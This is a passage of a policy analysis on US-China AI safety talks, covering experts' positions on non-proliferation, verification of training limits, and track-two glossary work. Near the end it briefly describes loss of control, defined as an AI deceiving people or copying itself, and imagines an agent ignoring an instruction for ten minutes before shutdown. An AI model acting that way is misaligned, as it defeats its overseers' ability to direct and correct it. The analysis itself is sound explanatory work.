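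Fu's position is the hardest to establish. AI Safety in China reported that she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, but gave no details. *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference* (2026), a summary of her reflections on the event, covers American diplomacy, Europe and Japan, with only a passing reference to technological cooperation. A year earlier, in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), Fu complained that some countries were trying to shut down collaborative platforms just when the world needed them. She clearly wants the two countries to work together on AI safety, but these remarks do not show that she favours any of the three kinds of non-proliferation.

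Her centre reported a more specific agenda in Munich that week, where it and Brookings brought together more than 40 people to discuss the terminology of "loss of control", how to grade AI risks, and misuse by non-state actors (CISS, 2026). Liu's later proposal covers many of the same topics, so the preference for shared terms extends beyond CISS to at least CICIR.

### Why terrorists are the easiest subject

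The experts often return to non-state actors because neither government has much to lose by opposing them, since state laboratories would keep their own capabilities. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) warns that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and that this would benefit neither China nor the United States.

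Three research assistants at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), where Cai is deputy director, described this advantage openly in their analysis of the May summit, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They judged that Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors moved the discussion away from military and technological rivalry towards a shared threat that both sides could accept. They also saw his wish to build "U.S. values" into AI models and spread them around the world as an ambition to set global norms. China might therefore agree with the purpose of a protocol against terrorists and still refuse it because Americans had written the rules.

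The case for denying models to terrorists does not justify a regime that lets some countries have them and not others. Such a regime would antagonise governments whose support China seeks and create the kind of "closed club" that Cai opposes. Sun also insists that cooperation between the two countries is not meant to create a "G2". He wants them to promote open-source technology to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

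In her August interview, Cai discussed France, Japan and other middle powers that fear dependence on the United States and China. She thought China should help them gain more technological choice and bargaining power, with China as one of their options. A regime that divided countries into haves and have-nots would give them less of both. Beijing might still accept such a regime if Washington offered it a privileged place, but the experts' concern about terrorists is not evidence that it would.

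The two governments both want to keep AI from non-state actors such as terrorists, but even this goal becomes contentious once it affects open-weight models, and discussion can quickly turn into complaints about Chinese companies. Jiang Tianjiao, another researcher at the Fudan centre, attended several side events on AI governance in Munich. In *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference*, Jiang (2026) wrote that European and American experts were especially worried about open-source models. He admitted that some Chinese developers had released models without publishing safety evaluations, which put the Chinese side at a disadvantage in these discussions.

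### Western analysts who would also keep it small

Several Western analysts also want the official talks to stay narrow, though they disagree about how narrow. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that the two sides should exchange information rather than negotiate. Officials and technical experts would explain how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and how they reduce those dangers. Neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's.

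They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, and their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In their account, each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and the two had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement. They allow that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come up after the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

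Singer (2026), also at Carnegie, proposes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* to start with tests for extreme risks, which he compares to crash tests for cars. He thinks talks are now possible because Chinese institutions have come to take these risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said their results resembled his company's.

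Singer rejects trading chips for safety commitments and calls a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable". He would also limit what the two sides tell each other, because specialised biological knowledge or methods for extracting sensitive data from a model could be dangerous to share.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, proposes a more ambitious "crisis management mechanism" through which the two governments would set red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Red lines on model theft and non-state use would be a form of non-state denial. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote the proposal, think it is too much to hope for in the next phase of the talks.

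Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that his crisis mechanism would first require both governments to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. One likely trigger for a notification is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He thought the channel could be useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

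James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at a Brookings discussion in October that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage. He thought the United States and China saw the risks too differently and lacked the data that such negotiations require (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

Some Americans want more. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to consider slowing frontier development in their September talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, has called for an agreement that places some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. But after the September summit, he told a panel that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could allow. American and Chinese experts who disagree about most of the technology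 rivalry thus expect fairly similar results from the talks.

### What people can say in public

The best argument for the narrow view is that it matches what Chinese experts publish. They ask for roughly the same things in May and in September, whether they are writing for Chinese or foreign readers. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a CISS collection on AI in China and the United States published in June, covers AI safety and ways to expand cooperation for a domestic audience. According to its introduction, the contributors drew on the centre's unofficial dialogues with Brookings, so their public proposals probably reflect at least some of what they have heard in private.

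But an expert's published opinions are a poor guide to what they would support if the government asked. Xiao wrote in September that Beijing had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda for the official dialogue. A scholar who called for a treaty then would have been taking a public position on national security before the government had, whereas few officials could object to a proposal for clearer terminology.

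Xiao also called for meetings where experts can disagree openly without political or reputational consequences for themselves or their employers, and without fear that future travel will be harder. She did not say which government they have to fear, but her call for such meetings implies that she thinks researchers cannot yet speak freely.

This explanation has limits. Yi Zeng and Xue Lan's appearance in Washington in April shows that people with links to the Chinese state can publicly call for slower AI development. The cautious experts' private views may also be less favourable to an agreement than their published ones, since a call for dialogue makes China look responsible and commits it to little. Their public caution does not show whether their private views differ, or in which direction.

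### Whether small steps could stop a dangerous model

Suppose Chinese and American laboratories have adopted the same test, and both find that a new Chinese model can help a novice design a pathogen. Under the experts' proposals, the two governments would describe the danger in the same terms and know whom to contact. But if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, the proposals would not require it to withhold them. An incident notice might come only after someone had used the model.

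MacCarthy and Schonander would leave restrictions on open-source models out of the talks. They think China would see any pressure to restrict these models as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry, and they point out that the United States does not restrict its own. They would welcome joint work on making open models safer, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do it. Their approach keeps the talks going, but it leaves out the easiest way for terrorists to get a dangerous model.

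The shared test might still help indirectly. Chinese officials who trusted the result could decide for their own reasons to stop the developer from publishing the weights, and American officials might do the same with an American model. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment article described a similar process, presenting CnAISDA, China's AI safety association, as evidence that safety ideas can spread between political systems without a treaty. This could keep dangerous models from non-state actors without an agreement between the two countries. But either government could change its mind if a dangerous model turned out to be commercially valuable.

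Incident notices have practical problems. Jiang reported from Munich that existing mechanisms for sharing information might not be working as well as expected, and that nobody had settled who should report an incident, to whom, how soon, or in what detail. Some of these questions were still open seven months later, when Sun, in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), asked the governments to name the responsible departments and decide which incidents require notification.

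Defenders of small steps reply that earlier arms control began this way. Xiao cites the Cold War's hotlines, confidence-building measures and arms control agreements. The history partly supports her. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and in August signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. In 1971 they promised to tell each other about accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and in 1972 they agreed to the first limits on their missiles.

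American and Soviet negotiators were already working on the treaties when they agreed to the hotline and the accident notices. They had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and missile limits since 1969, so the small steps were less important than the order of events suggests. Each side could also count many of the other's missiles by satellite. The United States and China have no comparable negotiations on limiting AI models, and without the audits that Cai rejects, it would be hard for either to check what the other had trained.

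Xiao does not promise that her steps would lead to limits either. She hopes that emergency contact points between agencies will become more permanent arrangements for crisis communication, and that the two countries will regain enough trust to manage their risks. Both governments could do all of this and still build whatever models they wanted. Of the five experts, only Liu raises a question whose answer could restrict them. He asks for a shared view of when training should stop, but does not say that either country would have to stop.

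## The view that China would not accept or keep a binding agreement

Chris McGuire makes the fullest case that China would neither accept nor keep a binding agreement on AI. He was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia before he worked on AI policy for Joe Biden. Before the May 2026 summit, he wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China was "extremely unlikely" to accept meaningful limits on its ability to catch up with the United States. He added that nobody could verify such limits and that China probably wouldn't abide by them.

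McGuire's argument is about mutual restraint. He is more open to denying dangerous AI to non-state actors, since he accepts that both countries have an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities and will eventually have to cooperate to do it. But he doesn't think Beijing puts that interest first. He thinks China's leaders worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists, because they are only about eight months behind and believe they can close the gap.

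McGuire's main evidence is the 2024 dialogue in Geneva. He says the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) also describes the Chinese side as trying to reverse American limits on technology, but adds that the Chinese proposed joint research projects. McGuire would presumably see those projects as another way for China to get the technology. He also cites strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) who describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages.

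In September he added a historical argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. Every bilateral agreement on strategic arms, he writes, came either when the two sides were roughly equal or after one had decided that it couldn't win. SALT I, the 1972 missile agreement, left the Soviet Union with more missiles but did not limit the number of warheads per missile, in which the United States was ahead. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that his country could not afford the arms race. McGuire knows of no case in which a trailing state accepted limits on a critical technology while it still hoped to catch up.

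China is a partial counterexample. In 1996 it stopped its declared nuclear testing and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty while far behind the United States, having carried out 45 tests to the Americans' more than one thousand. That treaty is multilateral, so it falls outside McGuire's rule, and neither country has ratified it. American officials have since accused China of secret tests, which Beijing denies.

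AI may also be harder to control by agreement than nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that some arms agreements rest on both sides accepting that they are equal and vulnerable to each other. If the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly, neither side has the same reason to accept equality.

McGuire wants Washington to tighten export controls until its lead grows to 18 or 24 months and China gives up hope of catching up. He expects that Beijing would then accept a deal, and keep it for fear that the Americans would detect cheating and retaliate. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody could verify an agreement. He seems to assume that much better American models would also be much better at catching violations, which is possible, but he doesn't explain how. In *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) describes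 a camp that expects progress only if the Chinese are desperate. Singer thinks that doing nothing in the meantime would be worse than an imperfect dialogue.

### Other sceptics, and who has refused what

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, compared AI unfavourably with the Cold War in September, telling Fox News, "We don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The National Institute for Public Policy thinks negotiators make a basic mistake when they treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology and thinks the real competition is over chips, factories and talent. The institute also published Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026).

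The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* takes a milder position. It supports continuous dialogue and voluntary norms but warns American officials, especially at the Treasury, against binding commitments that look good at a summit. The institute worries that the United States would constrain itself while China did not.

Sacks said that China had "already rejected" slowing down. Leia Wang, a non-resident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, similarly said in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that Beijing had rejected calls to slow the pace because it saw them as an American attempt to assert dominance. But these calls were a poor test of China's willingness to accept an agreement, because they came largely from American executives, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in the same essay as his call wanted Washington to keep slowing China's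 progress.

The US government has not offered to slow down either. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. China has turned down an unequal halt that American companies proposed, but nobody knows how it would respond to an equal one from the White House.

### Talks that never have to end

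Another worry is that China would just keep talking, rather than refuse an agreement or break one. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, favours talks but sets out the hawks' argument that Beijing has little reason to give anything up in direct negotiations. They argue that long talks preserve the status quo, which probably suits China in some fields, and let it look responsible in the meantime. The two sides may also agree on words that they understand differently. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean that it should be safe for its users, or that foreigners should have no hold over the technology China depends on.

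American negotiators also complain about the practical difficulty of talks with China. Seth Center, who led the American team in the 2024 dialogue, said in ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) that China's heavily "scripted" diplomacy does not suit a subject as new and fluid as AI. The Americans also find it hard to know who has the authority to negotiate, because several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI.

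The stalling argument assumes that Washington holds back while talks go on, but it did not do so this autumn. On 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. If Beijing hoped that talks would prevent new American restrictions, it has had little success so far. Stalling would be more useful to China if the Americans had promised not to add restrictions during the negotiations.

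Kimmel also polled 13 people on twelve possible subjects for an official dialogue. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six were involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. The former officials thought that only two subjects had a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost every subject. Kimmel drew the participants from his own contacts and their referrals, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts in general think. The officials may have been more pessimistic because they had experienced failed talks, or because most of those talks were about older and more contentious subjects than AI safety.

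### Four episodes and the Chinese account of them

Kimmel lists several episodes that make American officials doubt China's word, or its willingness to talk when relations are bad.

The most relevant case is a pledge about hacking that Xi and Barack Obama made in Washington in September 2015. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. The security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. By late 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency had publicly accused China of breaking the agreement, and American prosecutors had charged two Chinese men with taking part in a hacking campaign for the Ministry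 of State Security. China's foreign ministry said the Americans had fabricated the accusations and that the United States was the main culprit in large-scale cyber theft.

This episode is the strongest evidence that China might break an AI agreement. Xi made the promise himself, and it covered conduct inside computers that is easy to deny. But breaches were hard to prove because spying on a foreign company for military reasons was still acceptable under the terms. An American who caught a Chinese hacker had to show that the theft was meant to help a business, and Kimmel says neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

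In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China's foreign ministry responded on 5 August by cancelling three military dialogues and suspending cooperation on climate, drugs, crime and the return of illegal migrants. It said the visit had violated China's sovereignty and that the United States was responsible for the consequences. China was punishing the United States over Taiwan, not losing interest in issues such as climate change and fentanyl, and it could suspend a dialogue on AI for the same reason.

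China later restored much of the cooperation it had suspended. Military talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said that cooperation on drugs, illegal migrants and online fraud had "yielded positive results", according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China had suspended cooperation on two of those three subjects in 2022. Suspending a dialogue also does not break a binding commitment, so the episode is better evidence that cooperation with China is fragile than that China cheats on agreements.

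China's handling of the crisis hotline is more worrying. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises, but the PLA did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said afterwards that the balloon was a civilian airship, and that by attacking it the Americans had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation. The refusal was therefore deliberate. Washington saw the hotline as a safety measure that was most useful when relations were worst, but Beijing treated a call as something the Americans had to earn.

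Moscow and Washington used their hotline during the 1967 and 1973 Arab-Israeli wars, as War on the Rocks recounts, and Obama used a later version in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election. China's record gives less reason to expect an answer after an AI incident, which is why China-US Focus doubted the value of an AI hotline in 2024. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, but neither has yet had to use it in a crisis like the one in 2023.

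Kimmel's last example, which he considers the closest parallel to AI, is nuclear weapons. To him, China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads in mid-2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. The United States has a stockpile of about 3,700. China would still have far fewer warheads than the United States in 2030, but it could have enough to change how each side thinks about a war. In July 2024, Beijing suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

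The Chinese government denies that it is in a nuclear arms race. It says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, and that the two countries with by far the largest arsenals must cut theirs first. Americans often dismiss this as an excuse, but the same principle applied to AI is a reasonably clear negotiating position: China will not accept a ceiling that leaves the United States ahead. This fits McGuire's prediction about a halt at current levels. China could hold this position and still keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

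### What each kind of agreement would require someone to check

Compliance matters less if the other side can see a violation in time to respond. War on the Rocks suggests asking four questions of any AI agreement: what must a government observe, who must reveal it, what else does the observer learn, and does detection come soon enough to be useful? The answers depend heavily on which meaning of non-proliferation the agreement uses.

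If both governments promised to keep non-state actors from obtaining models that could help a novice design a pathogen, they would first have to agree on a test that identifies such models. Each government would then have to make its developers run the test before release, and the other would want some assurance that they had done so honestly. Getting that assurance is already a problem, since only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release in the past year, according to Concordia AI figures cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026).

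The next check is easy because everyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights, and foreign researchers can then download and test the model. Tech Policy Press reports that outsiders have done this with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it refuses requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do. If a company keeps the weights and sells access instead, foreigners can often pose as ordinary customers and see what the model refuses.

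Outsiders cannot easily check whether an AI developer protects its model weights from theft. Developers would have to describe their defences, which would also help spies. The two governments might have to settle for common security standards and each other's assurances.

An agreement to deny dangerous models to non-state actors would let both governments own them, so neither would have to check what the other's laboratories keep for themselves. That removes most of the difficulty of verification. Foreign monitoring can deter a government that fears embarrassment or retaliation from publishing such a model, which would be the most visible violation. But once a model is published, detection comes too late, because nobody can get the weights back from a terrorist who has downloaded them. Testing before release therefore matters most, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that such tests are still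 immature and mostly unstandardised. A model that passes may also prove dangerous months later, because developers update models after release and users discover new abilities.

A have/have-not regime needs all of this plus some monitoring of the countries that have given up frontier AI. Inspectors would look for large collections of chips in countries that had promised not to train frontier models. The United States and China would both want the inspections to work, and most have-not countries have few advanced chips to count. But if anyone publishes the weights of a frontier model, a have-not country can download them, so this kind of regime can't last unless the haves first control their own releases.

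Mutual restraint is far harder. To confirm that neither country was training a forbidden model, inspectors would have to take roughly the following steps.

1. Count the AI chips. Each government would declare how many it has, and the other would compare the figure with factory output, imports and estimates of smuggling.
2. Locate the data centres. The biggest use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide from satellites, but a developer could spread the work over smaller sites.
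3. Find out what the chips are doing. From outside, a data centre that is training a new model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need records, monitoring devices or people inside.
4. Compare each training run with the agreed limit, including later rounds of training that add abilities to a finished model.
5. Look for undeclared chips, and for research that lets developers build the same model with less computing power, which would make the original limit too generous.

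Missile treaties are of limited help with the third step. McGuire points out that until 1987 the superpowers verified their agreements almost entirely with their own intelligence, such as satellite photographs. Only then, 15 years after the first missile limits, did they accept binding and intrusive inspections. An agreement to halt AI training would probably need intrusive inspections from the start.

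### What researchers can offer now

MIRI published the most detailed proposal for such a halt in November 2025, a draft agreement built around a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model, and inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. Governments would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. MIRI believes the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admits that better training methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

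In a 2025 working paper for the research organisation RAND, Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and three colleagues were more cautious. They found that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into AI chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to the chips, and three rely on people, such as through whistleblower protection programmes. Because the methods overlap, a state that cheated would have to defeat several at once. But engineers have not yet built many of the devices, or tested them against a government determined to fool them.

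Governments can already track chips, use satellites to look for large data centres, interview staff and encourage whistleblowers. They can't yet confirm what a rival's data centre is training without also learning things the rival wants to keep secret. Jeremie Harris's claim that nobody can verify a Chinese halt with confidence is therefore fair for 2026, but Sacks's "we can't verify" is too sweeping if he means every kind of agreement. Lamberth and Scharre reached a similar view of military AI in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They thought a total ban was unworkable but that states could prohibit particular uses if they defined the ban clearly and could check compliance.

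The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, explain why better devices may not be enough. A state has to open itself up to prove that it is complying, and what it reveals may help its rival in a race or a war. The problem is severe for AI because an inspector could learn a company's training methods, which are worth copying. American officials who complain about distillation seem very unlikely to invite Chinese inspectors into an American data centre, and Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up".

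### Chinese views of inspection

Chinese experts seem to have published little about how anyone would inspect AI. In the clearest statement, Cai Cuihong rejects intrusive audits. She would accept exchanges on testing methods, which could help deny the technology to non-state actors but would not reveal a secret training run.

Her position resembles a long-standing argument by Chinese nuclear specialists that transparency favours the stronger side, because a small arsenal survives partly by being hidden. It is less clear that the same is true of AI. China's laboratories have few secrets that would let the United States destroy them, but they may not want Washington to know exactly how many restricted chips they have or where they got them.

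China does accept some foreign inspectors. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors regularly visit the chemical facilities it has declared. The convention applies the same rules to every member, and inspectors visit American plants too. Beijing's objection therefore appears to depend on who inspects whom and what the inspectors get to see.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account that is linked to Chinese state media but does not speak officially for the government, wrote before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules bind its own companies, the Associated Press reported. The condition is convenient for Beijing, but it is also reasonable. If American law does not require a company to test a model before release, the US government can't credibly promise that the company will.

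Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told ChinaTechNews before the summit that the two sides might take separate steps on safety and share more information, but would probably not agree on concrete joint measures. "It might also need some accident or crisis," he said. McGuire also thinks a crisis could change Beijing's mind, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to wait for one.

### Agreements that need less trust

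Several writers accept that the two countries distrust each other but argue that a limited agreement could still work. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but thinks restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Thorbecke has a more modest goal, which is for each government to know what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about it. She quotes Matt Sheehan's warning that otherwise each will assume the other has abandoned safety to win the race.

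These proposals work best for keeping dangerous models from non-state actors, because Beijing has its own reasons to keep a pathogen-design model from terrorists, even without American monitoring, and would gain little by cheating. McGuire would reply that Beijing currently cares more about catching up. If open-weight models are helping China win customers abroad, officials may tolerate some risk of misuse. The Americans would then need to check Chinese releases, but these are the easiest part of compliance to observe.

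Self-interest gives much less support to mutual restraint if a forbidden model might bring a decisive military advantage, because each government then has a strong motive to build it in secret. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that an interviewer asked JD Vance, the US vice president, whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

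Chinese officials can also ask whether the United States would keep an agreement. Trump said that when he brought up cyberattacks with Xi in May, Xi responded by talking about American attacks on China, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Washington has also withdrawn from agreements it had signed, including the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Withdrawing openly is different from cheating, but China could still give up a year of AI progress in return for an American promise and then see the United States withdraw. This mutual distrust is a good reason to want inspections.

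Supporters of talks can also blame vague terms for past failures. CNAS (2026) treats China's poor compliance with the 2015 cyber deal as a reason for vigilance but still recommends diplomacy. A better AI agreement would avoid words like "intent", so that an outsider could verify a breach without guessing the motive. For instance, the two governments could promise that no company under their control will publish the weights of a model that fails a named test for help with pathogens.

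Precise terms would have helped with the cyber pledge, but not with the other episodes. The defence hotline's purpose was clear, and the PLA still did not connect the call. China suspended climate talks in 2022 because of a dispute over Taiwan, not because the agenda was unclear. Another such dispute could just as abruptly halt an AI dialogue and any inspections that depended on it. A ban on publishing dangerous model weights would be more likely to survive if each government had already written it into its own law, since Chinese regulators could keep enforcing it while their diplomats refused to speak to the Americans.

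## How the unofficial dialogues work and what they have produced

Chinese and American experts have discussed AI outside official channels since about 2018. In some dialogues, policy experts and former officials meet privately and publish only a little of what they discuss, which gives them more room to find out why they disagree. In others, scientists meet for a few days and then publish a signed joint statement. These statements are better evidence than the private meetings of what Chinese participants will accept in public.

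### A round of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Fu Ying and John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution, started the dialogue between CISS and Brookings in 2019. Private donors pay for it. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names them as the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity.

Xiao and Zhu (2024) explain in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the organisers agree on the venue, topics, format and participants before each round. The two teams meet in third countries, and they kept up two rounds a year even when relations between their governments were at their lowest. Brookings calls these countries neutral, which seems to mean only that neither team is at home, since Munich has hosted at least three rounds and Germany is an American ally.

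The experts often work through imagined cases because there are few real examples of military AI to study. They have considered lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders in battle.

The two think tanks also invite official observers and send summary reports to government departments. This brings the dialogue close to track 1.5, but both governments can still ignore the results. R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability in the outcomes". He thinks mutual interest keeps the dialogue going, since the two governments don't trust each other.

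By June 2026 the teams had held 14 rounds, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the English edition of the CISS collection. CISS gradually built a stable team of researchers from several disciplines. People who know each other can resume an argument after six months, which helps when the subject is technical. Ryan Hass of Brookings said some meetings seem to achieve nothing and others suddenly achieve a lot, so a single round is a poor way to judge the dialogue.

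By the spring of 2024, the participants had agreed that armies should use AI-enabled weapons in line with international law, which requires them to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that people should supervise these weapons and that a person must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. (The two presidents affirmed a similar nuclear principle that November.) These principles restrict how armed forces use AI without limiting who may have it.

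The dialogue started with weapons, but its agenda has since widened. Xiao wrote in the June collection that track-two dialogues now cover loss of control, AI-enabled cyber threats and the use of AI in biology. The Munich round in February 2026 included misuse by non-state actors, so the question of denying them AI capabilities came up fairly late.

### Twenty-five terms

The best-documented product of the dialogue is a pair of glossaries. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in track-two talks with Chinese experts, told DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that people wanted a glossary because "we were talking past each other". He said it took the Americans a while to realise that the Chinese understood "lethal autonomous weapons" differently.

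Xiao and Zhu write that a working group on terminology reached "consensus on 25 terms". According to Brookings, when the teams discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024, they compared the definitions that their own governments' agencies had published rather than looking for a shared one. The consensus may therefore not mean that the two sides share 25 definitions.

Each side then published its own glossary. The American experts released Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) in August, and Tsinghua's CISS published its *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The American version began with about 25 entries, so the consensus was probably about which terms to define.

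The teams could not settle the difference between autonomy and intelligence. The American glossary defines autonomy as a system's ability to reach goals with little or no human supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. For intelligent weapons, the American experts borrowed a US standards agency's definition of intelligence in unmanned systems, which is based on the difficulty of the missions a system can carry out, the complexity of the environment, and the system's independence from people. Under these definitions, it would be hard to describe a weapon as intelligent without also calling it autonomous.

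The distinction between autonomy and intelligence matters because it affects which weapons a ban would cover. A simple missile can circle over an area and dive at any radar it detects. It is autonomous, because nobody approves the target, but it isn't very intelligent. A large AI model that recommends targets to an officer is much more intelligent, but it is hardly autonomous, because the officer approves every strike. A ban on autonomous weapons would cover only the missile, while a ban on intelligent weapons might cover only the model.

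The two governments have also defined autonomous weapons very differently. The American glossary uses the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons that an operator can still override. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China's government listed the basic features of lethal autonomous weapons, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns and expands its own abilities. Under that description, China could support a ban and still keep most of the weapons that the Pentagon considers autonomous. Xiao and Zhu conclude that the dispute over terms shows how hard AI arms control would be to carry out. They suggest that track-two researchers define levels of autonomy and intelligence and sort existing weapons into them.

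The teams moved on to terms about risk at their 12th round, in Munich in February 2025. They proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Under the American definition, a risk is "existential" if the event would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make at least half of global infrastructure or habitable land unusable. That is much less severe than the extinction Yi Zeng warned the UN Security Council about.

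In January 2026 both sides published definitions of "loss of control". The Americans define it as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. The Chinese experts wrote in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) that Chinese literature has no established definition. They treat loss of control as the opposite of control, so anything that falls short of the definition of control counts as a loss.

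The Chinese approach could be broader or narrower than the American one, depending on how demanding a standard of control people choose. Suppose an AI agent ignores an instruction for ten minutes before an engineer shuts it down. This is a loss of control if control means that a system always obeys, but not if it means that people can stop the system when they need to. Two governments that had promised to report every loss of control to each other would have to agree on a definition before they knew whether to report this incident.

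The American glossary has no entry for proliferation or non-proliferation. The closest entry is "dual-use technology", meaning goods and technology with both civil and military uses. "Non-proliferation" would be a good candidate for the next edition because it can mean at least three different arrangements.

### Scientists who sign in public

IDAIS, a series of meetings between prominent scientists, began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started it with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the first meeting. Its account, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), lists Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation as partners.

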